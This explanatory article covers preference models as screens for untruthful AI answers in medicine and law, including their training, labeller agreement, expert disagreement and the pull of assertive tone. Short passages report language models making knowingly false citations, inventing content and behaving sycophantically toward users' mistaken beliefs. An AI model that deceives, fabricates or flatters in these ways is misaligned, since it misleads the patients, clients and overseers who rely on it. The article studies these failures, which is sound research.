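# Reliability of preference models for detecting untruthful outputs in expert domains

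## What a preference model learns and what detecting falsehood requires

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of several pieces of text people would choose. Developers train it on human rankings of answers that a language model has generated, and it then gives any new answer a numerical score. Most developers use it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they adjust a language model until its answers score higher. A preference model used this way is usually called a reward model. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) mentions a second use, as a filter. A hospital or a law firm might want a screen, which is a filter that flags some answers for expert review and lets the rest pass.

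The people who ranked the answers often lacked the medical or legal training to check them. Whether a low score still indicates a false answer depends on what the score measures, which depends on how developers build the model.

### From rankings to scores

A preference model is trained on prompts (questions or instructions to a language model), each with two or more answers. A person called a labeller reads the answers and ranks them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered about 65,000 choices between pairs of summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to rank four to nine answers at once. This saves effort because one ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

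The preference model starts life as an ordinary language model. Stiennon and colleagues took one that they had already trained to write summaries and added a final layer that outputs a single number. The network reads the prompt and the answer together and computes a score, r. A formula from statistics then links scores to choices. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank competitors from the results of pairwise contests, and *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) credits Zermelo with a similar model in 1929. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model sets

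P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the model predicts that a labeller will choose A 82% of the time. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

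Training consists of adjusting the network so that the choices labellers actually made come out as probable as possible. For one pair, the quantity to reduce (the loss) is

loss = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5 the loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose A, and 1.70 if the labeller chose B. Training averages this over all pairs and lowers the average.

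The formula does not include expert verdicts. If labellers pick a confident false answer over a hesitant true one 82% of the time, a preference model that predicts their choices perfectly will score the false answer 1.5 points higher. Preference models can come fairly close to this. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared predicted with actual choices and found that models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness were very well calibrated, meaning that the score differences matched the rate at which labellers preferred one answer to the other. This is good evidence that the models can predict labellers' choices, but it doesn't show whether the preferred answers are true.

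A preference model might still detect falsehoods that its labellers could not. The underlying language model learned a good deal of medicine and law from its original training text. If labellers reward true answers where they can check them, training might make the score depend on that knowledge, even in fields where the labellers were guessing. The training loss doesn't require this, so only a test against expert verdicts can establish whether it happens.

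Askell and colleagues argued early on that when each example is simply right or wrong, it would be better to train a model to predict "correct" or "incorrect" directly. Their experiments weakly support this. Training on pairs of better and worse examples clearly beat imitating good examples when the task involved degrees of quality, as with summaries, but brought little benefit on right-or-wrong tasks, such as judging whether code passes its tests.

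### Why scores from different questions do not line up

Adding 100 to both scores above gives 102.0 and 100.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the loss doesn't change. The same is true for any constant c, because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) explain in *Poolwise* that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the training loss, the ranking of answers to each prompt or the pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher).

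The prompt offset is the part of a score that depends only on the question, not on the answer. Training on pairs does not determine it. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with human-written demonstrations. Each shift applies one constant to every score, so it does not remove differences in offset between prompts.

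For someone who wants the best of several answers to one question, none of this matters. A screen is another case, because it typically receives one answer to each of many questions and has to decide which of them look bad. Suppose a preference model has scored a sound and a false answer to each of two questions:

| Question | Answer | Score | Score with 2.5 subtracted for the drug question |
|---|---|---|---|
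| Drug interaction | sound | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Drug interaction | false | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Inheritance | sound | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inheritance | false | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The model ranks both pairs correctly in both columns of scores, so its pairwise accuracy is 100% in each. Its loss is also the same. In the right-hand column, flagging every answer that scores below zero catches all the false answers and no sound ones. No threshold can do this in the other column, because any threshold high enough to catch the false answer about drugs also flags the sound answer about inheritance.

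Offsets in real models are less arbitrary than the algebra allows, since one network scores all prompts and may pick up regularities across them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six openly available reward models, three of them trained only on pairs, by keeping the highest-scoring 30% of a pool of answers to many different prompts. These answers were more helpful than a random selection, and subtracting an estimate of each prompt's typical score made the selection worse for all six models. The offset therefore carries some useful information, at least about general helpfulness. But this does not show that the offset for a question about drug interactions tracks how often answers to it are false.

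Developers can fix the offset by changing the labels. One way is to collect absolute ratings, say from 0 to 4, and penalise the model for the distance between its score and each rating, which pulls the average score for a prompt toward the average rating. Another is to ask labellers to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical requirement to compare answers only within one prompt, and argues that comparing across prompts can improve the quality of the labels. However, a labeller might then have to judge whether an answer about kidney disease is better than one about inheritance without being able to check either. Both methods put scores for different prompts on a common scale, but that scale still measures what labellers like.

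Even after the offset is fixed, a score is not the probability that an answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point about Bradley-Terry models and recommends a separate calibration function to convert scores into probabilities whenever they are used to decide which answers to accept. Fitting such a function for truth requires a set of answers that experts have already judged for correctness.

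### Scores, written judgements and LLM judges

The model described so far is a scoring preference model, which takes in text and outputs a single number. That number combines accuracy, clarity, tone and everything else that influenced the labellers, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how this goes wrong. If most of the preferred answers in the data are detailed or polite, training may increase the weight given to detail or politeness on all questions, including those where they are irrelevant.

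A generative preference model also learns from rankings, but it writes out a judgement before giving a verdict. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) treats this explicit rationale as the fundamental difference from older reward models. Some designs produce both a written critique and a numerical score. The written judgement is useful for screening because an expert reviewer can see which claim the model flagged.

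An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to compare or grade answers. For instance, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked two commercial models to rate the helpfulness of each answer ten times with a single digit, then took the mean. Neither model had been trained on rankings for that purpose.

The literature does not consistently separate trained reward models from LLM judges. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, counts the LLM judge as the most common kind of generative reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ranks trained reward models and LLM judges in a single table, marking the judges with an asterisk. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) more carefully separates models that output a number, language models further trained as judges, and language models that were only prompted. The source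 of a trained model's labels also needs checking, since the rankings in preference data may come from humans, automatic checks or other language models (Malik and colleagues, 2025).

Much of the recent evidence on detecting errors concerns LLM judges, which, unlike preference models, have not learned what lay labellers chose on the task being judged. A judge's mistakes come from gaps in its knowledge, the wording of the prompt, and its general training, which may well have included ordinary human feedback. It could easily beat a preference model on a medical question that baffled the labellers, but it could also lose to one where the labellers judged well. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) gave several language models the instructions that human annotators had received for deciding whether a summary is attributable to its source article. On nearly 7,800 summaries,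 all the language models did worse than a model trained on human judgements of that exact question, though Gehrmann allows that quirks in the annotations may explain part of the gap. Results on LLM judges are therefore only indirect evidence about preference models.

### Kinds of untruthful answer

An output is untruthful if it states something false or leaves a false impression, whether or not it was meant to deceive. This definition covers cases that need quite different checks.

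The simplest kind of untruthful output is a false statement, such as an answer that gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult as 8 grams when it is 4. Labellers who know the correct figure, or are allowed to look it up, will rank that answer below a correct one, and a preference model can learn from their choice. If they don't know the figure and can't look it up, they can infer only that at least one of two conflicting answers is wrong. Labellers also have to rank one answer above the other when both are false.

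An answer can mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, it might state that a drug halves the risk of stroke but omit that the risk falls from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. A labeller has to notice the omission to mark the answer down, and omissions are harder to notice than errors. Comparing two answers can help, because the other one may include the missing figure. Misplaced confidence can also mislead. Askell and colleagues say that an honest system should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, which no labeller can check from a single answer.

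A language model can also make claims that its source does not support. For example, it might summarise a lease and write that the tenant may leave on two months' notice, though the lease has no such clause. A statute might grant that right, but the summary would still misreport the lease. Rankings are most likely to expose this kind of error, because a patient reader can find it by checking the lease, without legal training. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors mark invented content in tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. They found it in 41% of outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3 and 21% of outputs from the version trained on human feedback. The main obstacle is length, because a labeller can check a summary of a two-page letter but would struggle to check one of a 400-page trial record.

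The last kind is the knowingly false statement. For example, a language model may correctly say, when asked directly, that a higher court has overruled a judgment, and then cite that judgment as good law in a draft brief. Whether the citation is a lie or a mistake depends on the model's internal state when it wrote the brief. Ouyang and colleagues distinguished truthfulness from honesty because measuring honesty would require comparing an output with the model's "belief", which they had no way to determine. Rankings cannot help, because labellers see only the text. A preference model gives a lie and an honest mistake the same score if the wording is identical, so it might flag the false citation but could not show that the language model knew it was false.

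### What labellers can check

Most of these cases depend on what a labeller can find out, and an expert domain is best defined the same way, as a field in which a typical labeller cannot tell true claims from false ones with the time and sources allowed. This definition is deliberately relative to the labeller and the checking conditions. A cardiologist is an expert labeller for a question about heart rhythm but a lay labeller for one about inheritance law. The paracetamol dose falls outside any expert domain if labellers have two minutes and a search engine, but inside one if they have twenty seconds and no search. Anyone can check whether a lease contains a certain clause, but it takes a lawyer to judge whether a court would enforce it.

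Early preference modelling moved steadily away from tasks that labellers could check. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. Non-expert contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and chose the better, usually within five seconds. They could also mark the clips as equally good or impossible to compare. The method was meant for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. To allow for slips, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random. In an expert domain, the likelier problem is a mistaken belief that most labellers share, which doesn't tend to average out over many comparisons as random slips do.

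Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in 2020, using summaries of Reddit posts. They kept only forums that the general public could understand, and they counted a summary as accurate if its statements appeared in the post. Labellers had the post in front of them, so they had everything they needed to check accuracy.

Ouyang and colleagues dropped that restriction when they trained the InstructGPT models in 2022. The prompts came mostly from users of OpenAI's models and could be about anything. OpenAI selected about 40 contractors to rank the answers, partly for their ability to spot harmful text, and asked them to take truthfulness into account as best they could. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, the contractors prioritized helpfulness in the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

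At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues studied how preference models improve with size, and Bai and colleagues then collected comparisons from crowdworkers who chatted with a model about topics they chose. The instructions asked for the more "helpful and honest" reply and warned that lying isn't helpful. But Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check facts much, and report that they often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

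Their preference models failed in a similar way on a question about how US presidential elections work. One reply was an admission of ignorance. The other, fluent and apparently sourced, put the total number of electors at 270 and the votes needed to win at 250, when the real figures are 538 and 270. The preference models scored the second reply far higher, although a crowdworker could have corrected both numbers with one search. Bai and colleagues caution that researchers wrote the false reply by hand, whereas the preference models had trained only on text generated by language models, and that this unfamiliarity may explain the false reply's high score.

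## Collecting the rankings: what agreement between labellers shows

How the developer organises the work affects whether a labeller catches an error like the wrong number of presidential electors. The developer chooses who ranks the answers, how long they have, which sources they may use, whether they may answer "cannot tell", and how many people see each pair.

Experts cost more than lay labellers, so a fixed budget buys fewer of their rankings. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) gave dietitians and clinical psychologists a $75 gift card each for judging 25 pairs of answers and explaining their choices. Lay users on an online platform judged the same pairs for about $12 an hour.

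With more time and a search engine, labellers can answer some questions that would otherwise need an expert. A chatbot is a riskier aid. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions from a language model swayed crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, but leaves open whether specialists would be swayed less. Two labellers who consult the same chatbot will probably agree more often, including when it is wrong.

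Ranking tasks usually force a choice, so a labeller who has no idea which of two answers about kidney disease is right still records a preference, and training gives it the same weight as an informed one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that adding a "don't know" option to a survey shifts the answers dramatically. But labellers can use the option to skip hard pairs, which may leave few rankings on the questions that matter most for medical or legal screening.

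Showing each pair to only one labeller gives the largest dataset, but then the developer can't measure how often labellers agree. A developer can compromise by showing a sample of the pairs to several labellers.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two labellers choose the same answer. Two people tossing coins would reach 50%, so the figure is hard to interpret until one subtracts what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa does this:

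kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two labellers would agree if each kept their usual mix of verdicts but ignored the text. With two equally likely choices it is 50%, so 80% raw agreement gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is common. Suppose two doctors each mark 90% of answers "acceptable". They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of answers by chance alone, so 80% raw agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero. Rankings of two answers shown in random order avoid this problem because each position wins about half the time.

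For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + leftover variance)

An ICC of 1 means that all raters give each answer the same rating. An ICC near 0 means that knowing which answer a person rated barely helps to predict the rating. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

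### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two labellers judge pairs in which one answer is true and the other false. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 80% then implies that each labeller is right about 89% of the time. The equation has another solution, 11%, because two labellers who are each wrong about 89% of the time would also agree 80% of the time. Choosing 89% means assuming that the labellers do better than chance.

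It is harder to defend the assumption that labellers' errors are independent in an expert domain, where the same confident wording can mislead everyone. Suppose fluent errors mislead both labellers on 20% of pairs, and each is independently right on 95% of the rest. They agree on all of the pairs that mislead them and on 90.5% of the others, so they agree on 92% of pairs overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.905). Each is right on only 76% of pairs (0.8 × 0.95), but someone who assumed independent errors would infer from 92% agreement that each was right on 96%.

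| | Independent errors | Fluent error fools everyone on 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers agree | 80% | 92% |
| One labeller is right | 89% | 76% |
| Majority of three is right | 96% | 79% |
| Limit with very many labellers | 100% | 80% |

The bottom rows show what happens when a developer pays more people to judge each pair. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that Condorcet's jury theorem can support a majority verdict on a factual question. In its basic form, the theorem says that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. With the shared error, adding labellers never raises the majority's accuracy above 80%.

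Training makes this problem worse because the labels on the misleading pairs are unanimous, so a preference model treats those pairs as the clearest cases in the data.

### Crowdworkers, specialists and language models

Agreement was moderate in the early crowd-labelled datasets. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labellers who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If the two choices are equally likely, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.26.

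Coyne recounts that OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, while Anthropic did not filter crowdworkers by agreement. Screening applicants this way can raise agreement on questions the researchers understand, but on a legal question that neither the researchers nor the applicants can judge, it may select people who share the researchers' mistakes.

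Szymanski and colleagues wrote 25 prompts in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o answer each one. In each field, ten specialists (dietitians or clinical psychologists) and ten lay users chose the better answer. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, once with ordinary instructions and once when told to act as an expert.

| Who agreed with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
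| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with lay users | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed with lay users more often than with specialists, and its explanations often missed errors that the specialists caught. One dietitian, for instance, rejected an answer that blamed carbohydrates alone for a health risk. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that developers tuned GPT-4 mostly on lay preferences, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation.

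The study is so small that each prompt accounts for four percentage points, and the gain from telling GPT-4 to act as an expert is one prompt per field. The paper reports a significance level below 0.0001 for the gap between lay users and experts. To get that figure, it must have counted each person's choices separately, but the 250 choices aren't independent, because ten people judged the same 25 pairs.

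It also doesn't report how often lay users agreed with experts, and the other figures allow only a rough estimate. In dietetics, GPT-4 differed from lay users on 20% of choices and from experts on 36%. Because each pair had two options, lay users and experts must have differed on between 16% and 56% of choices.

Newer language models have come closer to specialists. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had experts, lay people and language models rate AI-written emotional support on three factors called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The figures below are kappas that give partial credit for near misses, except for the ICCs in the last row.

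| Who agreed with whom | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (a language model) with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Lay average with the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Individual lay raters barely agreed with one another, but their average agreed moderately well with the experts, so some of their errors must have cancelled out. The language model agreed with the experts more closely than the lay average did. The Reframe and Endorse columns don't show that it also outperformed the experts, because, as the paper warns, an average of two experts is steadier than either one and therefore easier to agree with.

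Two other studies also found crowdworkers further from the reference raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that a panel of language models agreed with human coders more closely than crowdworkers did on the texts of 11 of 14 papers. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48% of conversations where experts considered the reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding.

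So the lean toward lay opinion in 2024 may have been specific to GPT-4 or to the task. All of these results measure closeness to other people's judgements, mostly about tone and support. They don't show how often an expert or a model would notice a wrong drug dose.

### When experts disagree

Replacing lay labellers with experts does not guarantee consistent labels. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses to invented mental-health messages, 90 from each of four language models. The psychiatrists did not know which model had written each response. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, they rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

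Agreement was poor on all eight factors. The ICC was lowest, at 0.087, for boundaries and ethical disclaimers (which covers how clearly a response states the limits of an AI system) and highest, at 0.295, for active listening. Correctness, meaning conformity with clinical evidence, is the factor closest to truthfulness and had an ICC of 0.204.

Averaging several raters helps in a predictable way. The ICC of an average of k raters is

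k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

For correctness, this formula gives 0.43 with three psychiatrists, which matches the value in the paper. By the same formula, reaching 0.75 would take 12 psychiatrists.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that labellers disagreed most on the most dangerous material. The mean absolute deviation, which measures how far apart the ratings lay in points on the scale, was 0.60 for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations and 0.57 for self-harm, against 0.46 for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The difference between suicide and attention deficit is statistically significant, but it is only about a seventh of a point.

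These ICCs probably understate how well the psychiatrists would agree on rankings. The most lenient psychiatrist gave an average rating of 4.19 and the strictest 3.64. A constant difference in strictness lowers this kind of ICC, but it doesn't change which of two answers each psychiatrist prefers. An ICC also falls when the answers are all of similar quality, because there is less variation between them to detect.

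Rankings would not have made the data on boundaries usable, though. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, so a forced choice between two responses would usually have been arbitrary.

That psychiatrist explained the low marks in an interview. A response earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The most lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The two disagreed about whether a response needed the reminder, though they could have agreed on whether it contained one.

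A screen for untruthful answers has to separate disputes of fact from disputes of judgement. In English law, a claim for breach of an ordinary contract generally has to start within six years, and a lawyer who says ten is wrong. But two good lawyers may differ on whether the client should sue or settle. If a developer asks labellers only which answer is better, the labels mix both kinds of disagreement.

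Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer discussion would have led their psychiatrists to agree, because one of them would have had to give up a defensible view of good care. This is persuasive for boundaries but less so for correctness, since experts who disagree about a maximum dose can look it up. The interviews also cover boundaries much more than correctness, so it isn't clear how much of the low agreement on correctness came from disputes over facts.

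General medicine has a similar problem. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases in a large dataset for evaluating medical AI. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between pairs of physicians and between physicians and a model. The paper cites a suggestion that evaluations may increase disagreement when they rely on expert opinion instead of published clinical guidelines. If so, giving the experts a common guideline should settle many of the factual disputes but not the disputes about practice.

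### Evidence and authority

How a developer should handle disagreement between labellers depends on why their opinions count. Coyne describes three possible reasons. Labellers may be extending the designers' judgements to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may be providing evidence about a fact. Or they may have the authority to decide how the system should behave, as a representative assembly has the authority to decide policy.

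Judging whether a drug interaction is dangerous requires evidence, so labellers should be people who are likely to know, and the instructions should ask what they believe to be true. Agreement between labellers is a relevant check, but they may agree because they share the same error. If experts disagree with the developer, the developer has a reason to change its mind.

Whether a medical chatbot should open every reply with a disclaimer is closer to a question of authority. For a question like this, Coyne would choose labellers at random from the public, or at least choose a representative group, and would not expect them to agree. Low agreement may simply reflect the range of views in the population, so removing labellers who dissent would defeat the purpose of consulting them.

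The psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries fits this second description better than the first. The strict psychiatrist had not spotted a fact that the lenient one missed, so averaging their ratings does not get closer to the truth. Someone has to decide which standard applies, and in a hospital that could be whoever is responsible for clinical policy. Jafari and colleagues add that patients and carers also have a stake in the decision and may want something different.

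Expertise and representation can overlap. Coyne points out that people who would suffer a harm are sometimes the only ones able to foresee it, which makes a varied group of labellers useful even for gathering evidence. For example, a patient may know that an instruction is impossible to follow at home, while the cardiologist who wrote it does not.

Many labelling instructions mix these roles. OpenAI told the InstructGPT labellers to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that this leaves labellers unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal judgement, and that the confusion may explain some of the low agreement in the field. He proposes splitting the task into separate questions and choosing suitable labellers for each. For a screen, that would mean asking experts whether an answer contains a false or misleading claim, and separately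 asking them or other people which answer a patient or client would prefer.

Splitting the task also affects quality control. Developers often test labellers on questions the developers have already answered. In an expert domain, the developers may know no more than the labellers, so the answers have to come from qualified people or a reference source.

### Labellers who contradict themselves

The psychiatrists rated each response only once, so some of their disagreement may come from individuals who would have rated the same response differently on another day.

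Ghafouri and colleagues examined how consistently the same person rates nearly identical material, using two public datasets of human ratings on a 100-point scale. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. The researchers counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. That happened in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, where they matched items more loosely because no prompt appeared twice.

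Some of the reversals were extreme. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to nearly the same request in different technical wording. The second example is relevant to medicine and law, where a lay reader may respond to technical wording without understanding it.

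In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, so the inconsistency did not average out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether that filtering would produce a better preference model, and their data cover everyday chat and harm, not specialist facts.

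They connect the problem to a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse. Many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no settled opinion. A lay labeller comparing two treatments for kidney disease could easily be in the same position.

A developer can estimate how often a labeller guesses by showing them some pairs twice, several weeks apart. Suppose the labeller guesses at random each time on a share g of the pairs and answers the rest the same way both times. Half the guesses will match by chance, so the two sets of answers will agree on 1 − g/2 of the pairs. Agreement of 90% would then mean the labeller guessed on 20% of them.

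Consistency checks miss labellers who rely on a bad rule. Someone who always picks the longer answer, for example, will be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly acknowledge that these checks cannot detect a labeller who misreads the criterion in the same way every time.

### Estimating expertise without an answer key

If some labellers know more than others, a developer would like to give their rankings more weight. Testing everyone on questions with known answers could identify these labellers, but experts have to write the answers. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate each labeller's reliability without an answer key, using only the labels and a record of who gave them.

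The method trains a language model to predict the right label and gives each labeller i a number βᵢ between 0 and 1. With K possible labels, it assumes that

P(labeller i gives label y) = βᵢ × P(model predicts y) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

A labeller with β = 1 follows the model's prediction of the right answer, and one with β = 0 picks at random. Training adjusts the model and all the β values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If the model can predict a labeller's labels from the text, their β rises and their labels have more influence on the model, but if the labels look random, β falls and they have little influence.

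Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled as personal attacks or not. They deliberately mixed labels from the 150 workers who agreed most with a reference standard and the 150 who agreed least. With only one label per comment, which makes majority voting useless, REALM reached 92.4% accuracy on test comments, against 84.7% for ordinary training on the same labels. REALM brought no meaningful gain with a group of trained raters who were all about equally good.

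REALM also worked better than two alternatives when most labellers were unreliable. In a simulation with biomedical research questions (answer yes, no or maybe), three labellers each labelled every question, but one was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. A model trained with REALM scored 60.8%, against 28.5% for one trained on majority votes. The Dawid-Skene method, a standard technique from 1979 that infers each labeller's error rates from the pattern of their labels, scored lowest, at 18.6%, because it followed the unreliable majority.

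Preference data are harder for REALM because each comparison has only two options. With four options, errors spread evenly over the three wrong answers suggest guessing, but with two options there is only one wrong answer, so a careless labeller and an uncertain model produce the same pattern of labels. On a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, REALM estimated β at between 0.28 and 0.44 for a labeller who was right 90% of the time.

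REALM still ranked the labellers in the right order, and accuracy still improved. A developer can therefore use the β values to decide which labellers to trust more, but should not read 0.28 as a labeller's accuracy. Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested only fixed sets of labels, on models with at most 780 million parameters. One could apply the formula to rankings by replacing the model's prediction with the Bradley-Terry probability, but they did not try this.

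Fluent errors are a more serious obstacle. The simulated labellers made random mistakes or each had their own pattern of mistakes, but no simulation had all of them misled by the same text. A labeller who always prefers the more confident answer is easy to predict from the text, so REALM might give that person a high β and an expert who disagrees a lower one. The language model's own knowledge could correct for this on familiar topics, but it would worsen the problem wherever the model has learned the same misconception.

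Comparing a labeller's choices with expert verdicts on a modest set of pairs gives a direct estimate of their accuracy, without relying on agreement between labellers. If a labeller gets 40 out of 50 such pairs right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 67% to 89%. If they get 160 out of 200 right, it narrows to between 74% and 85%.

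## What people reward besides accuracy when they rank answers

A labeller who cannot check a drug dose still has to choose between two answers, and may choose the one that sounds more certain, is longer, seems to cover more of the question or fits what the labeller already believed. Checking facts takes effort, and Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) point out in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that annotators look for shortcuts and so tend to judge answers by superficial properties.

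People have some reason to rely on these cues. A doctor who is unsure will often say so, so a doctor's confident tone is some evidence that the claim is right. But a language model can produce the same tone for any claim.

A preference model learns cues such as confidence because they predict which answers labellers choose. Suppose that every pair contains one true and one false answer, and that labellers can check 30% of pairs. They pick the true answer when they can check and the more confident one when they can't. If the false answer is more confident, they pick it 70% of the time, so the model gives it the higher score.

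Now suppose the true answer is the more confident one in half of all pairs. Confidence alone would then predict 85% of the labellers' choices, while truth alone would predict 65%. Confidence is also much easier to detect in text than truth. Both differences push training towards favouring confidence, even though these labellers never chose a false answer when they could check.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

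Hosking and colleagues measured how tone affects people's ability to spot errors. They used news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, mostly written by language models. In their first experiment, one group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score.

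Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating most. Factual errors and misreported source material had much smaller effects. Crowdworkers also marked the errors, so the regression can measure only the effect of errors they noticed.

The second experiment varied the tone by using hidden instructions to the language models to answer cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The figures below are the percentages of texts with a factual error, excluding refusals.

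| Tone of the text | Crowdworkers found an error | The researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in assertive texts as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers found them less than a third as often, even though they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

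Hosking and colleagues based their figures on only about 60 texts per tone, and they acknowledge that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased. Cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But these limitations don't explain why crowdworkers reported fewer errors in the texts that contained more of them. The texts covered ordinary subjects, and lay labellers are unlikely to do better on specialist topics such as kidney disease.

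Crowdworkers also gave higher overall scores to texts that other crowdworkers had rated as more assertive (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be partly because good answers sound more assertive. The hidden instructions give better evidence of cause and effect. Texts generated with an instruction to be assertive scored slightly higher than those with no instruction about tone, and those with an instruction to be cautious scored lowest. However, the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which would lower scores whatever the tone.

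Length had a similar effect. Crowdworkers preferred longer texts up to the point where repetition set in.

Asking labellers about accuracy separately does not fully solve the problem. In some pairs, Hosking and colleagues included a text written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant but also as less factual, though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Their poor overall impression of the text seems to have affected their judgement of its accuracy.

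### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy usually means output that wins approval in unwanted ways, such as by confirming a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for its source in answer comparisons that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more authoritative or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworker's choice.

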